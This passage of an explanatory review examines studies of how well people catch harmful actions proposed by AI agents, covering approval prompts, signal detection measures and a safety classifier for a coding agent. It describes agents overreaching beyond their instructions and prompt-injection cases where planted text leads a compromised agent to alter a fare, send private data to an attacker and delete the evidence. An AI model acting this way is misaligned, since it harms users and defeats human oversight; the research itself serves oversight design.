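Halfway through the study, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three solutions. Participants had fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this and fixed 18 of 35 afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks produced evidence of the defect, and they were better at recognising it. Average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

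No comparison group worked without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Suspicion may also explain some of it, since one participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

A visible failure may also have briefly made people more alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

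If alertness does change this quickly, a single rating at the end of a session won't distinguish careful decisions from careless ones. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a study of how well people detect deepfakes, had a similar problem because it collected one confidence rating per set of videos, after participants had finished both rounds. It therefore couldn't show whether feedback had changed their confidence.

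### Does this apply to approval prompts?

Grunde-McLaughlin's and Dissanayake's teams both studied finished work. Their participants could inspect an answer or run code, and many spent several minutes doing so. A user at an approval prompt has to judge an action that hasn't happened yet and may decide in seconds. Time spent could be a poorer guide there, because a long pause may only mean that the user was interrupted. Confidence could also work differently as a measure when there is no result to look at.

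Hossain and colleagues recorded participants' confidence in their decisions about actions awaiting approval. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.210 with a conventional prompt and 0.143 with their own interface. Most of this difference can be explained by the accuracy of the decisions, which rose from 68.3% to 80.8%, rather than by people knowing better when they were right. If everyone in each group had always given a confidence equal to the group's accuracy, the scores would have been 0.217 and 0.155. The actual scores were only slightly better, so the confidence ratings did little to separate right decisions from wrong ones.

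### Which self-reports are worth collecting?

Overall questions such as "Do you understand what your agent does?" are useful for finding out whether users feel informed, but they can't show that users' understanding is correct. Average confidence can't show this either when a researcher compares two prompts.

It is useful to have participants rate their thoroughness after each action, as long as the researcher compares each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings. A question about relevant skill, asked once at the start, takes little time and can help explain why participants miss different things. It also helps to ask people why they allowed or refused an action. The participants who wrote that the agent's steps looked reasonable showed the researchers what had misled them, which a rating from 1 to 7 could not have done. An "I'm not sure what this does" option is useful because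 people have little reason to claim ignorance falsely, and a prompt that often gets this answer probably needs rewriting.

Confidence is most useful when researchers record it with each prediction. Suppose two participants both predict that the auditor will receive only totals, one with 95% confidence and the other with 55%. Both get the question wrong, but they may need different help. The doubtful participant might have opened report.csv if the prompt had made that easy. The confident one had no reason to open it, so the prompt itself would have to show that the file contains individual invoice rows.

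## How well do people judge actions when judging is their assigned task?

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval prompt that does show what report.csv contains. Text just above the buttons states that "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that the email would transfer the file to the auditor. The prompt also quotes the user's instruction and links the statement to the earlier steps that support it. The user still has to compare the consequence with the instruction, because the prompt doesn't label the email a violation.

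To test this consequence summary, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and asked them only to approve or deny an agent's proposals. After two practice rounds, each volunteer judged 12 proposals. Six were harmless and six were planted actions, meaning harmful or out-of-scope actions that researchers insert to see whether people stop them. In two-thirds of the planted actions, the harm depended on earlier steps, as in the invoice example. In the rest, the harm was visible in the request itself.

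Each volunteer used one of four interfaces. The plain prompt gave a short description of the action, and the detailed prompt added the exact file, recipient and other settings. The log added the user's instruction and a chronological list of all earlier steps. The consequence summary contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the action's overall effect.

In the results below, the catch rate is the share of planted actions that people refused, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless actions they refused.

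| Interface | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed prompt | 56.7% | 10.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence summary | 75.8% | 14.2% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

### Why the log is the fair comparison

Volunteers approved 55.0% of harmful actions with the plain prompt and 24.2% with the consequence summary. But the plain prompt left out the user's instruction and the agent's earlier steps, so the difference mainly shows that people decide better when they have the relevant facts.

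The log contained those facts, and people who used it approved 32.5% of harmful actions. This means 22.5 points of the 30.8-percentage-point improvement came without a summary. The remaining 8.3 points are the best estimate of the summary's added effect. Hossain and colleagues put this effect at 7.9 points after adjusting for differences such as task type and number of steps. Their 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% probability of containing the true effect under their statistical model, runs from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. With only 20 people per interface, the summary could have reduced harmful approvals substantially or increased them slightly.

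The summary's clearest advantage over the log was speed. The median decision was 5.4 seconds faster with the summary (interval 0.1 to 11.0 seconds). Volunteers found the two about equally demanding, and both much more demanding than the plain prompt.

People approved some harmful actions even when all the facts were on the screen. When the harm was visible in the request, they approved 10 of 40 harmful actions with the log and 7 of 40 with the summary. When the harm depended on a connection across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each interface. A one-sentence summary may be too short to explain how data passed through two or three intermediate files.

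The comprehension scores are harder to interpret without the questions, and the paper doesn't give the number of answer options. The percentages are consistent with one scored answer per decision (for example, 137 correct out of 240 is 57.1%). If each question had two options, correcting for guessing would lower the plain prompt's score from 57.1% to 14% and the summary's from 81.7% to 63%. With four options, the corrected scores would be 43% and 76%.

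If the comprehension questions asked about earlier steps, people given the plain prompt could not have found the answers, and their low score reflects only what the prompt left out. Comparing the log with the summary avoids this problem because both contained the same facts. The adjusted comprehension score was 5.1 points higher with the summary than with the log (interval −4.1 to 14.8).

### Better judgement or more caution?

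People who used the consequence summary refused more harmful actions than people who used the plain prompt, but also more harmless ones. They may have understood the actions better, or seeing so much evidence may have made them warier of every action.

Signal detection theory can separate these explanations. It applies to any decision based on imperfect evidence, such as whether a defendant is guilty. Accuracy in such decisions depends on how well people can tell two situations apart and how cautiously they respond, according to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

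Signal detection theory assumes that each proposed action arouses some amount of suspicion. Harmful actions arouse more on average, but a harmless email with an odd file name can seem more suspicious than a harmful one with a tidy name. On a graph, the suspicion aroused by harmless and harmful actions forms two overlapping bell curves. A person refuses an action when their suspicion passes a cut-off.

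Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. A person with a d′ of 0 can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Someone with a d′ of 1 and no leaning towards approving or refusing would catch 69% of harmful actions and wrongly refuse 31% of harmless ones. With a d′ of 3, those figures would be 93% and 7%.

Response bias, or c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. Its sign depends on which answer researchers treat as "positive". *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that check other models' work, treats refusal as the positive answer, so a positive c in that study means a leaning towards approval.

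Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out how to calculate such measures. If H is the catch rate and F is the false refusal rate, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The formulas assume that both curves are equally wide.

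For the plain prompt, the catch rate of 45.0% gives a z of −0.126 and the false refusal rate of 8.3% gives −1.383. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of 1.26. Adding them and multiplying by −½ gives a c of 0.75. The same calculation for all four interfaces gives:

| Interface | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Detailed prompt | 1.45 | 0.56 |
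| Log | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consequence summary | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Both explanations are partly right. People with the consequence summary were better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. They were also more willing to refuse, though they still leaned slightly towards approval.

The greater readiness to refuse probably raised the catch rate more than the increase in d′ did. If only c had changed, falling from 0.75 to 0.19, the catch rate would have risen from 45% to 67% and false refusals from 8% to 21%. If only d′ had changed, the catch rate would have risen to 55% and false refusals would have fallen to 5%.

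The evidence is also stronger for the fall in c than for the rise in d′. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent gives 95% intervals of 0.30 to 0.84 for the fall in c and about 0 to 1.06 for the rise in d′. The true intervals are probably wider, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. The difference in d′ between the log and the summary is 0.17, much smaller than its margin of error of about 0.5.

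Refusing more readily is sensible if an unwanted disclosure would do far more harm than a delayed email. But a designer who wants people to understand actions better shouldn't count extra caution as understanding. Half of the proposals in this study were harmful, a much higher proportion than users normally see, and that can affect how readily people refuse.

### One group, different people

The d′ and c values above come from pooling the decisions of 20 people, which can misrepresent each person. Suppose two people both have a d′ of 2. One leans strongly towards approval (c = 1) and catches 50% of harmful actions while refusing 2% of harmless ones. The other leans strongly towards refusal (c = −1) and catches 98% while refusing 50%. Their combined rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of 1.28 and a c of 0. The pooled result makes both look worse at judging actions than they are, and hides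 that they need different help.

Calculating the measures for each person is better, but six harmful actions per person are very few. A volunteer who catches all six has a catch rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual remedy, which Chen and colleagues apply, is to add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of actions. Six out of six then becomes 6.5 out of 7, or 93%. This makes the calculation possible, but one careless click can still change a person's score considerably. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) offers software that calculates the measures for each individual, but argues for multilevel models, which estimate individual and group tendencies together.

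Researchers should report c even when accuracy doesn't change. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. When the AI recommended an answer, people needed less evidence to say the theme was present. Their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people who worked without AI, depending on the design, but accuracy and d′ did not clearly differ. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but knowledge made no difference to c.

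That experiment did not involve approving an agent's actions, but a description such as "Run the test suite" could act as a recommendation because it presents the action as an ordinary part of the job. A prompt with such a description might make users more willing to approve without making them worse at telling actions apart. A study would need to measure c to find out.

### Actions that nobody requested

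The harm in the invoice example came from an attacker, but an agent can also exceed its instructions because it is trying to be useful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested how people respond to such overreach. The 113 participants, all US residents who did not work in the software industry, supervised an imaginary assistant for a day while it sorted their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport, and finished their trip plans.

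The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking the ride to the airport, were necessary for these jobs. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them. Participants saw every action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved.

Yan compared three ways of handling permission. In the first group, 34 people approved or denied every action. In the second, an AI model had already allowed eight necessary actions, and 44 people decided on the other ten, which included all seven overreach actions. In the third, 35 people set rules before the day began by choosing "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

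Rules written in a calm moment blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action separately (95% interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the AI-assisted design, though that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan initially assigned participants at random but later added more to the rules group only. Among the participants assigned at random, the difference between rules and separate approval was similar, at 25.0 points.

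Participants chose "Ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules left most decisions open, and participants often said yes when asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

| Overreach action | Approved when people decided on every action | Approved when a rule said "ask" |
|---|---|---|
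| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

The right-hand column leaves out people who had already banned or automatically allowed that kind of action. Those who chose "ask" may have been more open to it than those who chose "never", which would raise the approval rate. But this can't explain the whole difference, because when every overreach action is counted, including those a rule blocked, 60% went ahead in the rules group and 40% in the group that decided on every action.

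Yan's study can't show why the rules group approved more. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already been careful. People with rules also saw a different mix of prompts, with fewer harmless requests. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so their reports didn't reveal that one design was letting more overreach through.

Probably few people misunderstood these actions. "Read your private messages" needs far less explanation than an email whose attachment came from the wrong file. People who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each, which is enough time to read a short sentence. They may have approved actions because they weren't paying attention, trusted the assistant, or actually wanted the action to happen. Yan's results are therefore better evidence of what people will permit than of whether they can tell what an action will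 do.

### A one-minute game

Programmers often face proposals that are much harder to read. In a browser game on scalex.dev, the player is in charge of a coding agent and approves or denies a series of commands. According to the site's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, people had played the game more than 40,000 times and made 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them.

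The miss rate depended heavily on the kind of threat:

| Kind of command | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive, such as deleting everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the computer's settings | 23.8% |
| Sending data out, or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the project, such as stored passwords | 35.0% |
| The most-missed single command, a familiar-looking project script | 64.7% |

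One command in the game had an ordinary name, like `npm test`, but ran a script that sent data to an outside server. The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed the script's contents, but almost two-thirds of players approved the command. Players missed this and two similar scripts 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other threats that sent data out or ran untrusted code.

This looks like the invoice problem again, since the prompt seems ordinary and the evidence is in an earlier step. But players had little time to find it. Each game lasts 60 seconds, according to scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, and players averaged about ten decisions per game, or roughly six seconds each. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically took 38.6 seconds with the log, and they caught 51 of the 80 harmful actions that depended on earlier steps. The tasks were too different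 for a direct comparison, but we can't tell from the game whether programmers would miss the script if they had time to read.

Players also refused many harmless commands. They blocked 45% of requests to delete files that the project could rebuild and 43% of requests to stop a program to free its network port. These commands may have alarmed players in a hurry because they delete or stop something. The write-up gives no overall false refusal rate, so we can't calculate d′ or c for the game.

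Players' results varied widely, but some of that variation could be chance. Of the players, 35.2% caught every threat and 7% approved every command. Ten decisions would usually include only three or four threats, so even if every player had the same two-in-three chance of catching each one, between 20% and 30% would catch them all. Some of the perfect scores also came from players who refused nearly everything. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

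The large number of decisions doesn't make the game representative. People chose to play it, many probably after seeing it on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They were racing for points, and a mistake froze the game for a few seconds. Anyone who played twice could remember which commands were threats. A few people skipped the game and sent invented scores to the server, including one for 465 decisions in a minute.

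The overall miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how well programmers judge commands at work. The differences between commands are more trustworthy, because players judged all of them under the same time pressure. Self-selection alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference in miss rate between obviously destructive commands and a familiar script.

Game players missed threats that involved reading sensitive information, such as passwords, about three times as often as obviously destructive commands. Reading a file can't damage it, but if the file contains passwords, the agent may be able to pass them on. The results therefore also raise doubts about the common preference for granting read-only access. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of software practitioners, 98.1% were more willing to grant it than other kinds of access.

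### What counts as a harmful action?

A catch rate depends on the researcher's list of harmful actions. If participants disagree with the list for good reasons, the catch rate will partly measure that disagreement.

Yan counted the assistant's call to the airport to confirm a flight as overreach because the assistant had no instruction to make it. But 88% of people who decided on every action approved the call, and many travellers would probably be glad to have their flight confirmed. With the call included, these participants caught 60% of overreach actions and wrongly refused 6% of necessary ones, which gives a d′ of 1.81. Without it, they caught 68%, and d′ rises to 2.02. Removing this one action from the overreach category therefore changes d′ by more than the difference in d′ between Hossain and colleagues' log and their consequence summary.

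Yan recognised this difficulty and distinguished what the task authorised from what the participant wanted. A person can want the assistant to ask before booking a ride the task requires, or be happy with insurance they never requested. Participants had also read that there were no right or wrong answers, and that their job was to "make decisions as it acts, like supervising a new assistant". Nobody told them to refuse everything outside the original request, so approving the lounge pass was not necessarily a mistake.

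People's earlier preferences don't settle the matter either. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want the assistant to handle actions like these. Participants in the rules group later received 56 requests for kinds of overreach about which they had answered "Never", and they approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the details, and others may have clicked without thinking. Participants' verdicts on the completed actions would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report them.

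Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, did more to separate understanding from preference. They asked about 200 people which personal data an assistant could share with other software. In 5 of the 20 questions, the assistant requested something the task didn't need, and every question came with a warning that this might happen. Participants also selected the data they thought each task required.

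People shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, and about 38% of the time when they correctly judged that it didn't. A better explanation of the request might have changed the decisions of people who misjudged what the task needed, but it would probably have had less effect on those who shared data they knew was unnecessary.

Refusals had the same problem. Participants withheld a child's name 65% of the time and passport information 54% of the time, and the study counted these refusals as inappropriate when the task needed the data. But half of the people who withheld an account password had named finance as an area where they worried about privacy. They may have understood that the task would fail and decided that completing it wasn't worth the risk.

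The game had a different problem: some of its commands were harmful only on certain computers. One command would read the player's shell profile, a file of settings that a terminal loads when it starts. Some programmers keep passwords for online services in this file, while others keep nothing sensitive there. The game counted the command as a threat, and 45.9% of players approved it. Players who were thinking of their own computers could have been right to approve it.

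The same uncertainty affects commands that the game counted as safe. Players blocked 59% of requests to download software packages from a different address. The requests were harmless because the address belonged to an internal server of the imaginary company, but players had no way to check that. Real users often know such details about their own systems and take them into account. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated or controlled environment.

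Researchers can avoid much of this trouble when they choose the actions. A planted action should break a restriction that participants have read, such as "summary totals only", and participants should know any facts about the setup that make the action risky. For example, before asking people to judge a request to read a shell profile, researchers should tell them whether the file contains passwords.

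It also helps to have several people label the actions before the study, using only the information that participants will have. If the labelers disagree about whether an action is harmful, the researcher can rewrite it, drop it, or report its results separately. Welcome extras such as the airport call are still worth including, because real agents will propose them. For those actions, the researcher should ask participants what they think will happen and whether they want that, and leave the answers out of the catch rate.

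## How many harmful actions do people catch when they are not told to look?

Hossain and colleagues' volunteers and the players on scalex.dev knew that their job was to judge an agent's proposals. An accountant who uses an agent to reconcile invoices is trying to finish that work, and approval prompts interrupt it. To test this situation, researchers give participants an ordinary task, insert a harmful action partway through, and record who stops it.

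### A fake installer among real games

Researchers tested security prompts this way long before agents needed approval. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) paid people one dollar to try three online games and answer questions about them, such as whether they had bugs. The first two games were on ordinary websites. The third was on a site the researchers had built, which showed a message that the game needed a newer version of Silverlight, a Microsoft browser plug-in. After a pretend download, participants saw what looked like a Windows message asking whether to install it.

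Some participants saw "Microsoft Corporation" as the publisher in the message, and others saw "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with an extra "i" and zeros in place of the letter "o". The message was only part of the web page, so neither answer installed anything. People who agreed to the installation then read that the game had gone offline. Each person saw only one installation message, because a second might have revealed what the study was about.

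Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had seen such a message, what they had done, and which publisher it had named. The last question separated people who had read the odd name and installed the software anyway from people who had never read it. The researchers then explained the deception and why they had thought it necessary.

The researchers ran the experiment to compare ways of drawing attention to the publisher's name. One version made people retype the name before they could install anything. Their preferred versions cut the share of people who chose the riskier option by up to half. A second experiment used a prompt more like an agent's approval prompt. The game asked for permission to store a website cookie or, in the suspicious version, to access all files and folders.

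An invoice study could follow the same plan. The researcher hires people to reconcile a month's invoices with an agent and tells them, truthfully, that the study is about working with agents. Most of the actions the agent proposes are harmless, but one would email the raw invoice rows to the auditor's test inbox. For other participants, that email contains totals instead. The invoices are invented, so no real data can leak. The researcher records each click, asks what the person expected the email to do, and then reveals which email was planted.

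Blinding means keeping participants unaware of which behaviour a study measures. Someone who discovers one planted action will start looking for others, so each person may provide only one or two useful decisions, whereas Hossain and colleagues got 12 from each volunteer. A blinded study may therefore need more participants to collect the same amount of data.

Blinding also raises an ethical question, since participants can't agree to something they don't know about. Prolific's *What are deception studies?*, a help page from a company that recruits research participants, defines them as studies in which researchers intentionally withhold or misrepresent information. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues hid their interest in security, and under each link they placed a notice that their university had no connection with the website, which was false for the third site, their own. They worried that a weaker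 notice would leave people more exposed if an attacker took over one of the real sites, and that changing the notice only for their own site might arouse suspicion. The invoice study would need to withhold one fact but wouldn't need to state anything false.

### One dangerous command in 1,053 coding sessions

Anthropic planted a hidden action to test how well people review a coding agent's prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

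Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it didn't run anything dangerous. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% interval about 12% to 16%). The rate fell as sessions went on, which fits the finding in *Harder to Ignore?*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, that repeating a pop-up many times cut the share of people who responded to a change in it to about a third.

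Anthropic also had the classifier behind Claude Code's automatic mode judge the same commands. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the tester refused a command that the classifier allowed. These figures are enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
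| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

About one in ten dangerous commands got past both the testers and the classifier. The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. They refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. This suggests that some commands were hard for both to detect, although six is a small number to draw conclusions from.

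### What 13.6% leaves out

The announcement doesn't say how often testers refused harmless prompts, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity (d′) or response bias (c). Testers with very different sensitivity and bias could produce the same 13.6%. Three possible false refusal rates illustrate this. The middle one, 3%, is about the share of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary use.

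| False refusal rate, if it had been | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0 | 1.10 |
| 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 |
| 1% | 1.23 | 1.71 |

If testers also refused 13.6% of harmless prompts, their 143 refusals of the dangerous command were no better than chance. If they refused only 1%, they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones about as well as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the plain prompt (d′ = 1.26). Those volunteers caught 45% of harmful actions because they were much less inclined than the testers to approve (c = 0.75). A clearer prompt might help people who can't tell the commands apart, but people who can tell and approve anyway probably need something else, such as fewer prompts.

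Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of harmful ones in real use, according to earlier published company figures cited in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). Those figures come from a different set of actions than the 89%, so they can't be combined with it.

Anthropic doesn't list the commands either, or say how many different ones there were, so readers can't check whether they were "clearly dangerous". This matters because miss rates in the scalex.dev game ranged from 12% for obviously destructive commands to 65% for a familiar-looking script.

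It is also unclear how much the testers knew about commands. The announcement calls them "professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) quotes in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Someone who tests software for a living may spend much less time with shell commands than someone who writes it.

The announcement reports no follow-up question like the one Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked about the publisher. The 910 testers who approved the command may have done so without reading it, misunderstood it, or understood it and thought it couldn't do damage in a test environment.

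The swap may have affected the result. Because only the prompt's text changed, anything the agent had written just before it presumably described the harmless command that was about to run. An attentive tester could have noticed the mismatch, but one who followed the agent's messages and skipped the prompt would have had no warning. When a real agent proposes something dangerous, its earlier messages are more likely to match the proposal.

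Anthropic used the study to support a product change. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in automatic mode. Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result, because automatic mode lets the agent work longer without interruption. Still, the comparison suits the decision, which was between a classifier and prompts as people treat them in practice. Most of these omissions could not explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The main uncertainty is whether testers treat prompts as users do.

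The comparison is less informative about comprehension. The classifier only had to review commands, while the testers had coding to finish. The study therefore doesn't show how many of the 910 would have recognised the danger if asked to look for it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense only if people do better when they know a particular decision matters.

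Willison accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but noted that the classifier let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Willison also called for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

### Agents that had turned against their users

The testers had a prompt that showed the dangerous command, but attacks on agents can be much harder to see. In the study of deception through agents, the 303 participants, most of whom felt sure that they could spot problems with AI, each did three tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. The study used nine scenarios in all, and the participants didn't know that it was about security.

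In one scenario, the agent compared the prices of two ride services. An attacker had tampered with the description of one service's booking tool, which led the agent to add $10 to the other service's fare. In another, invisible text in a job advertisement made the agent write "Universität" instead of "University" in a cover letter. In a third, the agent read an email containing hidden instructions, sent private information to the attacker, and deleted both messages.

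No approval prompt appeared before these actions, so participants had nothing to refuse. The researchers instead measured noticing by asking after the tasks, "Did you notice anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output?" They counted "Yes" or "Unsure" as noticing. Participants who gave either answer then described what had seemed wrong, and the researchers checked whether they had identified the attack.

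In the basic condition, participants saw one general warning at the start, and 8.6% noticed something wrong while 2.7% correctly identified the attack. A reminder next to every reply raised noticing to 20.0%. An alert that interrupted the task when the agent produced something suspicious raised it to 25.0%, and 17.2% identified the attack.

The size of each group is uncertain. The paper's text lists 101, 103 and 99 people, but its results tables list 183, 60 and 60. Both sets add up to 303. The percentages fit the tables if they are percentages of tasks, with three tasks per person. For example, 8.6% matches 47 of 549 tasks, but no whole number of people out of 183 gives that percentage. The overall noticing rate of 14.1% also matches a count of tasks, 128 of 909.

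The 8.6% is almost certainly a share of tasks, although the paper describes it as a share of users, so the share of people who noticed something at least once must be higher. Across all three conditions, the paper counts 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack. It also describes the groups as balanced, but they had 183, 60 and 60 participants. Researchers can plan random assignment to produce unequal groups, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which makes the comparison between warnings less trustworthy.

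All nine scenarios included an attack, so we don't know how often people would have reported something unusual after working with an honest agent. AI agents make ordinary mistakes, and a participant who reported one would have counted as noticing. In the basic condition, only about 15 of the 47 reports included a correct description of the attack. Some of the others may have been about something else.

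The 2.7% figure has the opposite weakness, because participants had to describe how the attack worked to be counted. Someone who wrote that one fare looked too high would have noticed what a traveller needs to know, even without guessing that an attacker had altered a tool's description.

The questionnaire may also have revealed the attacks to participants. In the example for the cover-letter task, participants were asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, and two questions later they read that one letter had contained manipulated content. If they filled in the questionnaires one task after another, they had good reason to answer "Yes" or "Unsure" about the next task. In that case, the true noticing rate would be even lower than the published one.

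People may have missed harmful actions without being careless. To detect the false fare, a participant would have had to look up the price elsewhere, and the email agent deleted the evidence of what it had done. It is harder to excuse participants who were shown the alert. They had to acknowledge it before continuing, yet they reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tasks in that condition. Several said that warnings made them feel safer, so they may have taken the alert as a sign that the system was handling the problem.

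### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the dark patterns people avoid when doing a task themselves with those they avoid when supervising an agent. Dark patterns are designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked consent box. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two participants, who didn't know the study was about manipulation, did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent on eight others.

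The agent was Operator, an OpenAI system that uses websites through a browser. Participants watched recordings of it, so everyone judged the same behaviour. They could pause the video at any time. Letting it continue counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

The avoidance rate was higher with supervision for ten of the 16 dark patterns, the same for four, and lower for two. The paper's text reports an improvement in 14 of 16 tasks, which counts the ties as improvements. Across all 16, the avoidance rate averaged 72% alone and 85% with supervision.

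Much of the credit belongs to the agent. When the researchers had tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If the recordings followed the same course, a supervisor who let the video play could avoid those 11 without noticing anything. The five cases in which Operator stopped to ask are better evidence of what the supervisors contributed:

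| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Consent box already ticked | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Consent box with confusing wording | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Data sharing as a condition of subscribing | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Data sharing hidden in the terms | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration form that blocks commenting | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Average of the other eleven | 89.9% | 98.4% |

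People avoided an average of 33% of these five when working alone and 54% when supervising. Each figure comes from only about 11 people, so one person changes a percentage by around nine points and the individual rows are rough. Operator's questions may also explain part of the increase. When it pauses for confirmation, it directs attention to one decision, as an approval prompt does, but it pauses only when it has found a reason to ask.

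The researchers' definition of avoidance makes the rates harder to interpret. For the last three dark patterns named, they counted participants as avoiding the manipulation only if they abandoned the task. So someone who read that subscribing meant sharing data and decided the subscription was worth it counted as having fallen for the manipulation.

Avoiding a dark pattern didn't require noticing it either. One shopping page labelled a product "300+ bought in past month", and anyone who bought a different product had avoided the dark pattern. Of the explanations people gave for their successes in the tasks they did alone, Tang and colleagues coded 47 as personal preference, such as liking a brand, and only 22 as recognising an attempt to deceive.

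### What people missed while watching the agent

After each task, participants also said whether they had noticed a dark pattern. They answered "No" 66% of the time after supervising and 59% after working alone. Each figure comes from about 176 answers, so the seven-point difference could easily be due to chance. The interviews are better evidence that supervision narrows attention.

Four participants said they had looked only at the product the agent selected, so they missed the manipulative claims attached to other products. Two more inspected only the browser tab the agent opened. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another participant accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the website and realised they might be too small.

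The display added to the difficulty. Eight participants said they often missed actions because they were switching between one panel with the agent's written plan and another with its actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice because the display didn't explain it, and the effort left them less attention for the website.

Supervisors tended to step in when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Stepping in protected some of them from manipulations they never identified. Reacting to unexpected behavior would be less useful in the invoice example, where the user expects the agent's request to email the auditor.

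### Why the rates can't be ranked

The studies that reported 13.6%, 8.6% and 85% counted different things as success, and a person who paid no attention would score very differently in each. Comparing these figures therefore doesn't show that people are much better at supervising agents on websites than at reviewing commands.

| Study | What counted as success | Score without paying attention |
|---|---|---|
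| Anthropic | Refusing one dangerous command | 0% by always allowing |
| Deception through agents | Answering "Yes" or "Unsure" when asked about anything unusual | 0% by always answering "No", 100% by always answering "Unsure" |
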